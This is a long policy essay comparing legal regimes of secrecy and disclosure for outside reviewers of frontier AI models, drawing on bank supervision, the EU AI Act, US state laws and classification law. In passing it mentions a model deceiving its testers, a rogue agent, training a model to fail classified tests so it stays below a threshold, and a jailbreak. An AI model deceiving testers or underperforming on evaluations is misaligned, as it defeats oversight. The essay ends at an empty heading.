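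Going public carries legal risk in both cases. A contractor who gives classified evidence to a newspaper risks prison, whereas a reviewer who reveals a developer's test result would probably face a civil lawsuit, and might lose, as Callington did on his first attempt. Someone who believes that a model threatens many lives could reasonably accept a lawsuit. So the view that contracts leave reviewers freer is right about the penalties for disobedience, but only partly right about the lawful ways to disclose.

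Congress can also subpoena a reviewer, which legally orders them to testify or produce documents. A reviewer bound by terms like OpenAI's could then disclose a finding that they could not volunteer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, and that Senator Ed Markey has said they will need "new forests" for all their subpoenas. A committee would first have to know which reviewer to ask, and OpenAI could use its right to take part in the proceeding to contest the subpoena before the committee heard anything.

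## Confidentiality set by statute instead of contract

A congressional subpoena can override a reviewer's NDA for one inquiry. Legislators can also make the NDA unnecessary by passing a law that gives a reviewer access, binds the reviewer to secrecy and specifies what the public will learn. The reviewer then owes the duty of secrecy to the state, so the developer cannot set the terms or ask for stricter ones in return for better access. Bank supervision in the United States works roughly like this. Most of the new AI laws make a developer publish documents or hire an auditor, but leave the auditor's secrecy to a contract.

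### Bank examiners and the reports that banks may not publish

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners inside large banks, but bank examiners get their powers from Congress. They can examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They grade the bank from 1 (the best) to 5 on areas such as capital, management and liquidity, and list the problems its managers must fix.

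A bank examination report remains the regulator's property even when the bank holds a copy. The bank may share it with its directors and staff, and on certain conditions with its lawyers and auditors, but it may not publish the report or advertise a good grade. Prosecutors can treat unauthorised disclosure as theft of government property. The Freedom of Information Act exempts examination reports from disclosure. An examiner who reveals a borrower's name without permission can go to prison for up to a year.

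Applying this rule to AI would remove developers' power to choose which outside findings become public. A developer can now decide which findings to mention in a system card, and most reviewers' contracts let it cut evidence from what they publish. A bank can do neither, because only the regulator decides whether any findings are released.

Bank examinations are kept secret for two main reasons. Depositors who heard of a poor grade might withdraw their money and bring down a bank that could have recovered, and bankers talk more openly to examiners who cannot repeat what they hear. The first reason hardly applies to AI developers, since they have no depositors. The second probably does, since engineers would be more willing to show a failed test to someone who could not publish it.

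A secrecy rule that belongs to the regulator can hide the regulator's mistakes as well as a bank's. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The public learned this seven weeks later from the Federal Reserve's own review, which also found that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems. Outsiders could not have criticised the supervisors for this earlier because they did not know about the warnings.

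Congress has made exceptions to this confidentiality. Regulators must publish their final enforcement orders, and since the financial crisis the Federal Reserve has had to publish a summary of its stress tests, which estimate how large banks would cope with a severe recession. The first results it published, in May 2009, showed that ten of the 19 largest banks needed a total of about $75 billion in additional capital. Investors reacted calmly, partly because the government had promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise. So a regulator can publish unwelcome results about named companies without ruining them, at least when it has a remedy ready.

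The criminal penalties have not prevented leaks. In 2014 Jason Gross, an employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, passed confidential documents to Rohit Bansal, a former colleague who had joined Goldman Sachs. Both men pleaded guilty to a minor charge of theft of government property and received probation. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's Department of Financial Services and later $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. The company that had used the secrets was therefore punished more heavily than the two men. An NDA between a developer and a reviewer cannot easily deter a competitor in the same way.

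Examiners are independent of the bank but not of their employer. The New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner, in 2012. She claimed that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit. The public could hear part of the argument only because she had secretly recorded her meetings.

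Banks also pay for much of their own supervision through fees, and a bank unhappy with its regulator used to be able to switch to another. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and which Congress later abolished. Compulsory review does not fully protect a reviewer's independence if the company can choose among reviewers.

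### The Huawei centre in Banbury

In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, by agreement with the British government. The centre's staff examined the hardware and source code that Huawei was selling to British phone networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, but the staff held high-level government security clearances.

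No statute created the centre. Huawei accepted it because the British market was valuable and the government could have made business there very difficult. The centre's staff therefore had two kinds of obligation, one as cleared people handling sensitive information about national networks and the other as employees handling Huawei's trade secrets.

In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised the arrangement as self-policing. The government responded by giving GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, a leading part in senior appointments and by creating an oversight board. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, chaired the board, and its members included Huawei executives, officials and phone company representatives. Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters.

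In July 2018 the board reported publicly that it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. One reason was that Huawei's software builds were not reliably repeatable, so the centre could not show that the source code it had inspected was the code running on British networks. In a harsher report in March 2019, the board described one product that contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and found no material progress on the earlier complaints. It also said that British cyber officials did not believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state.

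The board kept the details of individual vulnerabilities out of its reports because attackers could have used them, but it still gave readers a clear negative conclusion with reasons. The funding and the presence of Huawei's executives did not prevent this. METR has tried to do something close to this at Anthropic. However, the board was in an unusually strong position because the government could shut Huawei out of the market, and no private reviewer can threaten a developer with anything similar.

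Ministers did not act on the assurance alone, however. In January 2020 they allowed Huawei a limited role in Britain's 5G networks. They reversed that decision in July, after American sanctions had made Huawei's chip supply uncertain, and ordered phone companies to remove its 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

### Experts whom the European Commission appoints

The EU's AI Act comes closest to bank supervision. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model if the developer has not supplied enough information to judge whether it is obeying the law. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the severe harms that the most capable models could cause across the EU. It must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the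 evaluation, and a developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, access can include source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The European Commission may also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. Apollo Research, by contrast, agreed to talk mainly to employees whom OpenAI had approved. It is too early to know how hard the Commission will press a developer that resists, but on paper the European rules go further than anything a private reviewer has negotiated.

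A developer has little say over which experts the Commission appoints. The Commission can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, or directly from its scientific panel. The developer may object that an expert lacks independence or competence. If the developer proves this "manifestly and unequivocally", the Commission may end the appointment but is not required to.

The Commission must consider any contracts that the expert has had with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous twelve months. This safeguard is sensible, but the organisations with most experience of reviewing frontier models, such as METR and Apollo, gained it under contracts with developers. The rule does not disqualify them automatically, but the Commission may have to choose between experts who know developers' systems well and experts who have never had a contract with a developer.

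Article 78, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, imposes a duty of secrecy on everyone involved in applying the Act. Officials and experts must protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code, except where EU trade-secret law allows disclosure, for example to reveal wrongdoing. They may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the damage from a later theft, but it also prevents anyone from going back to the evidence if the evaluation turns out to be wrong.

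The duty does not restrict the authorities' power to issue warnings, so the Commission can warn the public without the developer's consent. An expert who finds something alarming cannot publish it independently under this provision. Neither Article 92 nor the July regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. European readers could therefore know less about a model than METR's readers do, even though the Commission's experts had seen more.

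Under the July regulation, the Commission also judges claims of secrecy once it has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine. It can make a company justify its claim document by document, supply a version that others may read, and describe each redaction. If the company does not reply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure, but it must first give the company a week to object and, if the company objects, wait at least another week before release.

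An expert who mishandles secrets can lose the appointment and may be liable under national law. Experts must also respect Article 339 of the EU's main treaty, which binds the Union's officials to professional secrecy even after they leave. The Commission may also have to pay for a breach. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the Commission in confidence about his employer's anti-competitive contracts. The Commission later gave Roche copies of documents that helped it identify him. Swiss police arrested Adams, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. In 1985 the European Court of Justice ordered the Commission to compensate him for only half of his losses because he too had been careless. A developer harmed by a leak from an evaluation could try a similar claim against the Commission, which is better able to pay damages than a small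 nonprofit usually is.

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The EU uses the Commission's experts only as a last resort. For routine work, it relies on its voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter dates from July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories to the Code must normally use independent external evaluators before releasing a model that poses systemic risk, but they appoint the evaluators themselves. They don't need external evaluators if they have already shown that a similar model is safe, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code calls for "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels to make this concrete, from querying the model with minimal information to full access to its internal workings and comprehensive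 documentation. They suggested the first level for a minor update and the last for a model whose release depended on the evaluation results.

The Code's most useful term for reviewers applies after a model's release. Signatories must give some external evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who publish in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure may not delay publication by more than thirty business days unless a longer delay is necessary, for instance because disclosing the findings would materially increase the risk. The contract excerpt OpenAI published has no deadline. In this one respect, the Code gives evaluators better publication rights than former CIA officers have, since officers can still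 wait months for a review.

Signatories must also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, but the AI Office receives the full versions. A signatory that breaks its promises loses an easy way to show that it is obeying the Act, and the Commission can then fine it for breaching the Act, though not for breaching the Code.

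### Illinois's annual audits from 2028

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 1, 2028, any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including by following its own published safety framework.

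The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines a legal right of access with private secrecy terms. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes. But the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and may impose "confidentiality requirements" and ban copying or note-taking. A leak by the auditor would therefore be a breach of contract, as it is for METR, and the Act's own penalties apply only to developers.

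The Act protects the auditor from some pressure. A developer cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, so whether it could audit Anthropic would depend on how Illinois interprets "financial interest". METR takes no payment but has used large amounts of free model credits, which might raise a milder form of the same question.

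Few organisations may qualify as auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional financial auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the required independence. A shortage would give auditors some bargaining power over confidentiality terms, because a developer that cannot find one is breaking the law.

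Within thirty days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The developer writes this redaction statement, and the Act does not entitle the auditor to tell readers whether the redacted passages mattered, a right METR has fought for.

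State officials are not much better placed to judge the redactions. The developer sends the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency the redacted report, and they can request access only to a version with redactions. The Act also exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from public-records requests, so legislators must have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps in a lawsuit. Until then, the officials who enforce the limits on redaction will see the same gaps as the public. The evidence will still exist, because the developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

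The Act does not stop a developer from quietly replacing an auditor whose draft it dislikes before the report is final, and the thirty days run only from the day the developer receives the report. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose recent disagreements. Illinois could have adopted a similar rule with little difficulty.

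The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum European fine for a developer with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million. A $1 million fine might cost such a developer less than the audit. The public report may put more pressure on the developer than the fine does, if the auditor finds something serious and the redactions leave the finding readable.

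### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to report serious incidents to the state. Neither law requires an outside reviewer. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they can decide how much to use them. This fits the industry's view. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers set up in 2023, describes its members as engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

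Redaction under California's SB 53 works much as it does in Illinois. The developer may cut information on similar grounds, must explain the cuts where it safely can, and must keep the original for five years. Unlike in Illinois, no outsider has read the original. When the California Governor's Office (2025) announced the law, it highlighted a civil penalty that the state's attorney general can enforce. The maximum is $1 million per violation.

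New York nearly went further, as the original RAISE bill would have required large developers to hire auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators dropped this from the final version, which takes effect in January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the final version gives rule-making power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the regulator that fined Goldman over the leaked bank documents. The department has long examined private companies and kept the results secret. The New York Legislature's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law when the office passes them to another government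 body.

California returned to the subject in September 2026 with two laws about reviewers. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop, by 2028, a process for designating "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The organisations may charge market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result. The agency must draw up procedures for suspending or removing them that cover conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Losing the designation would hurt a reviewer much as losing a clearance hurts an official, but the state would make the decision instead of a developer.

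Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and relevant funding, but not on its findings about individual developers. It may redact its own report. A developer's main incentive to hire such an organisation is that a court may consider the audit if someone later sues over harm from the model, although the audit will not decide the case.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive says it includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The registry could give the state a list of auditors to question about a bad audit, but it does not give the auditors a right to enter a developer's offices.

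| Law | Who appoints the reviewer | What the developer may hold back from the public | What the public gets | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | Business secrets, unless the Commission finds an overriding interest | Whatever the Commission decides to release | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken safeguards | Summaries, where needed for systemic risk | None of its own; fines under the Act may follow |
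| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, every year from 2028 | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details | A summary and the redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | As in Illinois | The developer's own framework and reports | Up to $1 million |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | Not covered, because the law requires no audit report | Nothing about individual developers | The reviewer can lose its designation |
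| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | As in Illinois | The developer's own framework and reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Only the first of these laws both gives a reviewer access and imposes a duty of secrecy that the developer did not write. But Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish its results, whereas Illinois requires at least a redacted report.

### The Trade Secrets Act and federal reviewers

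Congress could create a panel of federal employees to inspect developers, as it did for banks. Its members would immediately fall under the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), which is separate from the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Section 1905 makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose trade secrets or other confidential business information they learn in their work, unless another law authorises the disclosure. Anyone convicted faces up to one year in prison and must lose their job.

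Unlike section 1832, section 1905 does not require prosecutors to prove that the employee meant anyone to profit. A federal reviewer who published a developer's training method to warn the public would therefore be easier to convict than a METR employee who did the same, although the maximum sentence is much shorter than the ten years for theft of trade secrets. Prosecutions under section 1905 are rare, so dismissal is probably the greater threat.

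In *Chrysler Corporation v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under section 1905, but they can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing their information unlawfully. A developer could therefore try to block a release beforehand. Section 1905 does not apply to disclosures "authorised by law", so if the statute creating the panel required it to publish its findings on catastrophic risk, publishing them would not be a crime, and the developer would have a much weaker case in court.

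### Argus Leader and the public's right to ask

Anyone may ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information obtained from someone outside government. For decades, most courts required an agency to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to collect such information in future.

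The Supreme Court abandoned the harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food stamp payments. The Court ruled six to three for the stores. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in part, would still have required some genuine harm because he feared that agencies and companies could otherwise keep information secret simply by agreeing to.

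If an AI developer gives a federal panel the results of a failed safety test and the panel promises to keep them private, a newspaper that requests them will probably not get them, even if a competitor could learn nothing from them. Courts have also read section 1905 as covering at least as much as Exemption 4, so widening the exemption also widens the range of documents that officials may go to prison for releasing. In 2016 Congress told agencies to withhold records only if they can foresee harm from disclosure, but that rule does not apply where another law prohibits disclosure, and agencies can point to section 1905.

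The panel's own conclusions are easier to obtain. Exemption 4 covers information that came from outside the government, so the panel's judgement that a developer's safeguards were inadequate would not usually qualify unless it revealed what the developer had submitted. The panel could still withhold drafts and internal advice under a different exemption. OpenAI's published terms make a reviewer's conclusions confidential from the start, so a federal panel's final report would be considerably more open to disclosure.

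### Monsanto's property claim

If a panel had the power to publish companies' trade secrets, the government could have to compensate them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose its health and safety data and use them to evaluate competitors' products. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing the data. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use.

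Whether the government owed Monsanto compensation depended on what the law promised when the company submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so publishing data submitted in that period could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it knew the agency might disclose them and submitted them anyway in return for permission to sell pesticides. Even for the earlier data, the company could not block publication and could only seek compensation afterwards.

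Legislators who want an AI panel to publish would therefore do well to say so before it collects anything. If a panel promised secrecy for its first three years and then published the files from that period, the government could owe substantial compensation, since a method for training a frontier model may be worth far more than Monsanto's data.

But advance notice may not be enough. Monsanto received a licence in exchange, and American developers do not need a licence to release a model. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies give the state their ingredient lists, which it could publish for public health reasons. The judges did not accept that permission to keep selling cigarettes was a fair exchange for the companies' recipes. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015),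 holding that selling raisins was not a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop.

If a state published a developer's training methods, the developer could cite both cases against it. The cases would help much less if the state published a report that the developer's model had deceived its testers. Philip Morris's recipes were valuable because competitors could copy them, but competitors would not want to copy a model's deception.

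## Whether AI oversight could or should be classified

A government that publishes a developer's secrets may have to compensate the developer, as Monsanto argued. A government that wants to classify them has a more basic problem, because Executive Order 13526 does not cover research that a developer funded itself. Officials would first need some form of control over the research, or a new law.

### Contracts and government testing

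The simplest way for the government to gain control is to pay for the work. A company that accepts a classified contract has to follow the agency's instructions on what is secret, obtain approval for its premises and use cleared staff for the classified parts. If employees unexpectedly produce something that seems to need classification, they must protect it and send it to the agency, which has thirty days to decide whether to classify it. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so it already has a way to do this with four leading developers. But the agency's control covers only work under the contract, not the developer's earlier private research, and a developer can decline the contract.

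An agency that tests a model itself also owns the results and can classify them if disclosure would damage national security, although the model still belongs to the developer. Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) and METR each found that a model could break into the same industrial software. The NSA's report could be secret for ten years, while METR's could appear the next day if the developer agreed. If a METR researcher had also read the NSA's report under a clearance, the government could require that researcher, unlike colleagues who had not read it, to submit any writing on the subject for approval.

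Congress has given officials some power over information that the government never owned. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, they can order an inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret, and about 6,000 such orders are in force. The Act has little effect on frontier AI because only patent applicants receive these orders, and developers mostly protect their training methods as trade secrets instead.

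### The Atomic Energy Act and *The Progressive*

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes much further. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of enriched uranium and plutonium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. No official has to decide that a particular document is dangerous. A physicist who worked out a new bomb design alone at home would have created Restricted Data, so lawyers call the information "born secret". Anyone who discloses it with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help another country faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intended either result.

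In 1979 the government used the Act against *The Progressive*, a political monthly. The magazine had commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and relied on published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The magazine sent part of his draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that the draft contained Restricted Data, and the government asked a court to stop publication.

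Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979, although American courts almost never ban publication in advance. He doubted that readers could build a bomb from the article but thought it might help a medium-sized country to develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly banning the article would seriously infringe press freedom, but wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. Morland and the editors declined security clearances, which would have bound them to secrecy, so their own lawyers could not show them parts of the case.

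The injunction did not keep the information secret. A researcher helping the defence found a report with similar details that officials had mistakenly put on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. In September Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied weapons as a hobby, wrote his own account in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. *The Madison Press Connection* printed it on September 16, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

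*United States v. Progressive* ended before an appeals court could decide whether the government may treat privately produced information as secret from birth. The best authority for the idea is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. The Department of Energy applied the rule again in 2001, to a laser method of enriching uranium developed by the Australian company Silex Systems. Silex kept working with American partners under the restrictions, so no court ruled on that decision.

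Congress could write a similar law for AI, perhaps covering methods that make a model good at designing pathogens, but it would be much harder to define what the law covers. When Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, nearly everything Americans knew about atomic weapons had come from a government project. Private companies, universities and Chinese developers already share much of what is known about training AI models, and most techniques that improve a model at biology also improve it at everything else. Developers could also claim compensation, as Monsanto did.

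OpenAI's published terms already make a reviewer's findings confidential from the start, so a born-secret law would change a reviewer's position less than it might seem. But a developer can waive its own terms, while under such a law only the government could release a finding that was Restricted Data. The developer would also need permission to discuss its own model.

In the late 1970s Bobby Inman, the director of the NSA, suggested that the government needed authority over encryption research like its authority over nuclear research. Congress did not grant it, and from 1981 academics could choose whether to send their papers to the agency before publication. Public research later supplied the encryption that protects online banking and shopping, so the country was probably better off without that authority.

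In December 2026, the NSA said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The agency and other officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Officials could classify their own analysis of the discoveries, but unless the government had paid for the companies' work, they had to rely on the companies to keep the discoveries themselves secret.

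### Executive Order 14409 and the framework nobody can read

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 combines commercial confidentiality with state classification. It requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models have reached it.

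He also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The access is subject to nondisclosure, insider-risk and intellectual-property requirements, which protect the developer's secrets. An NSA employee could therefore owe separate duties of secrecy about the test and the model. The order rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance, so a developer can avoid the review by not taking part.

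The agencies had 60 days, and the White House said it had finished the framework on August 1. Fortune (2026) reported that officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others a few days later but would not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called that decision "baffling" and objected to rules that were both secret and voluntary. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

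Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) points out that the order never defines "covered frontier models". The government soon sent 132 pages, almost entirely redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On October 30 it withheld in full another 30 records, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that these include a seven-page document dated July 31, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

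The government withheld that document under exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and internal deliberations. It said it could not separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

The claim of classification is hard to reconcile with the August meeting. If officials showed the full text to company executives without clearances, they either broke the rules or did not think it was classified. They may instead have shown the companies a shorter, unclassified version, but then it is unclear why the public cannot read it.

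The reason to classify a test is obvious. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them and stay below the threshold. The case for hiding the procedure is weaker. An applicant for a security clearance can read the criteria that officials will apply, but a small developer cannot find out what the government would expect of it. The companies at the August meeting presumably can. In an open letter that The Next Web reported in September, signatories who disagreed about much else in AI policy argued that the government has a fundamental responsibility to share how it reviews frontier models.

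### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The instruction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department relied on export controls and cited an undisclosed national security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

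The two sides then negotiated in private. The department let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the restrictions on June 30. Later accounts described the concern as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. On June 26 OpenAI also limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration.

Commerce could do all this without classifying Anthropic's research, because export-control law let it restrict who could use a private product. It did not give its reason, so customers who had built services on the models could not judge whether the danger justified the shutdown. The ban would also have complicated outside review, since a foreign researcher testing Fable 5 would have lost access along with everyone else.

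Five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly) set out this timeline in an August 3 letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns but called its approach opaque and unpredictable. They asked what public standards officials use to decide that a model is a risk, what legal authority they have for restricting it, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the classified benchmarking, and in what legal capacity.

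Warner was vice-chairman of the Senate intelligence committee (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026) and could see classified information without asking for a public answer. But developers and customers cannot plan around a briefing he is forbidden to repeat. Warner and his colleagues wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and thought Congress should eventually write the framework into law. The administration was still withholding the framework at the end of October. From January 2027 the senators will be in the majority and able to ask again in hearings.

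### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The companies that signed the White House accord on September 29 promised internal controls and external audits. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it gives auditors no legal right to enter a company, and their duty of secrecy still comes from a contract, as in OpenAI's November programme.

Intelligence officials may now influence what the accord means in practice. On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton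 To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* relays a *Washington Post* report that intelligence agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15. Clayton and the national cyber director run its working group on the accord, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. It did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. Its 120 days end in mid-February 2027, so its main decisions were still to come in early December.

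Having an intelligence chief lead the task force does not make its subject secret. But companies will be sending their warnings to officials who are used to classifying what they write, and any analysis those officials add will belong to the government. If a developer reported a rogue agent, it could publish its own report, but the public might not be able to see the government's assessment of how serious the incident was.

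### Arguments for cleared reviewers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for bringing frontier AI under state security in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that developers were poorly protected against Chinese espionage, that only the government could supply the necessary vetting and secure facilities, and that work on the most advanced systems would have to move into such facilities within a few years. His argument was mainly about developers, but it also applies to any reviewer with an employee's access. A nonprofit that can read several companies' training plans would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, and METR took three weeks to notice that a thief was using one stolen key.

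Under classification, investigators could check a reviewer's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, which is more than METR's reference checks can do. Reviewers employed by the state would also have no reason to please a developer in order to be invited back. A reviewer who leaked classified information to warn the public could go to prison even if prosecutors did not prove that the reviewer meant anyone to profit.

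The evidence on theft gives this case only limited support. The Financial Times reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below the third of five security levels on a scale by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Daily Sabah noted that Reuters could not verify it. If it is accurate, a foreign spy has little need to recruit a reviewer, because the developer is the easier target. Clearances for a few dozen reviewers would leave the thousands of employees who know the same secrets under ordinary contracts. To make classification effective against foreign states, the government would have to extend it to the developers, which would require the contracts or the new law described above.

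The strongest proposal on independence comes from Mingyan (Iris) Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

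That would answer the objection to Accenture, which Anthropic pays. But the centres depend on the government, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the assessor and the agency it was checking would answer to the same secretary. The government is also a large customer of the developers. Liu's plan would work best for catching technical mistakes, because a centre has little reason to hide its disagreement about those. It would work less well if a secretary wanted a particular model approved.

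### Arguments against

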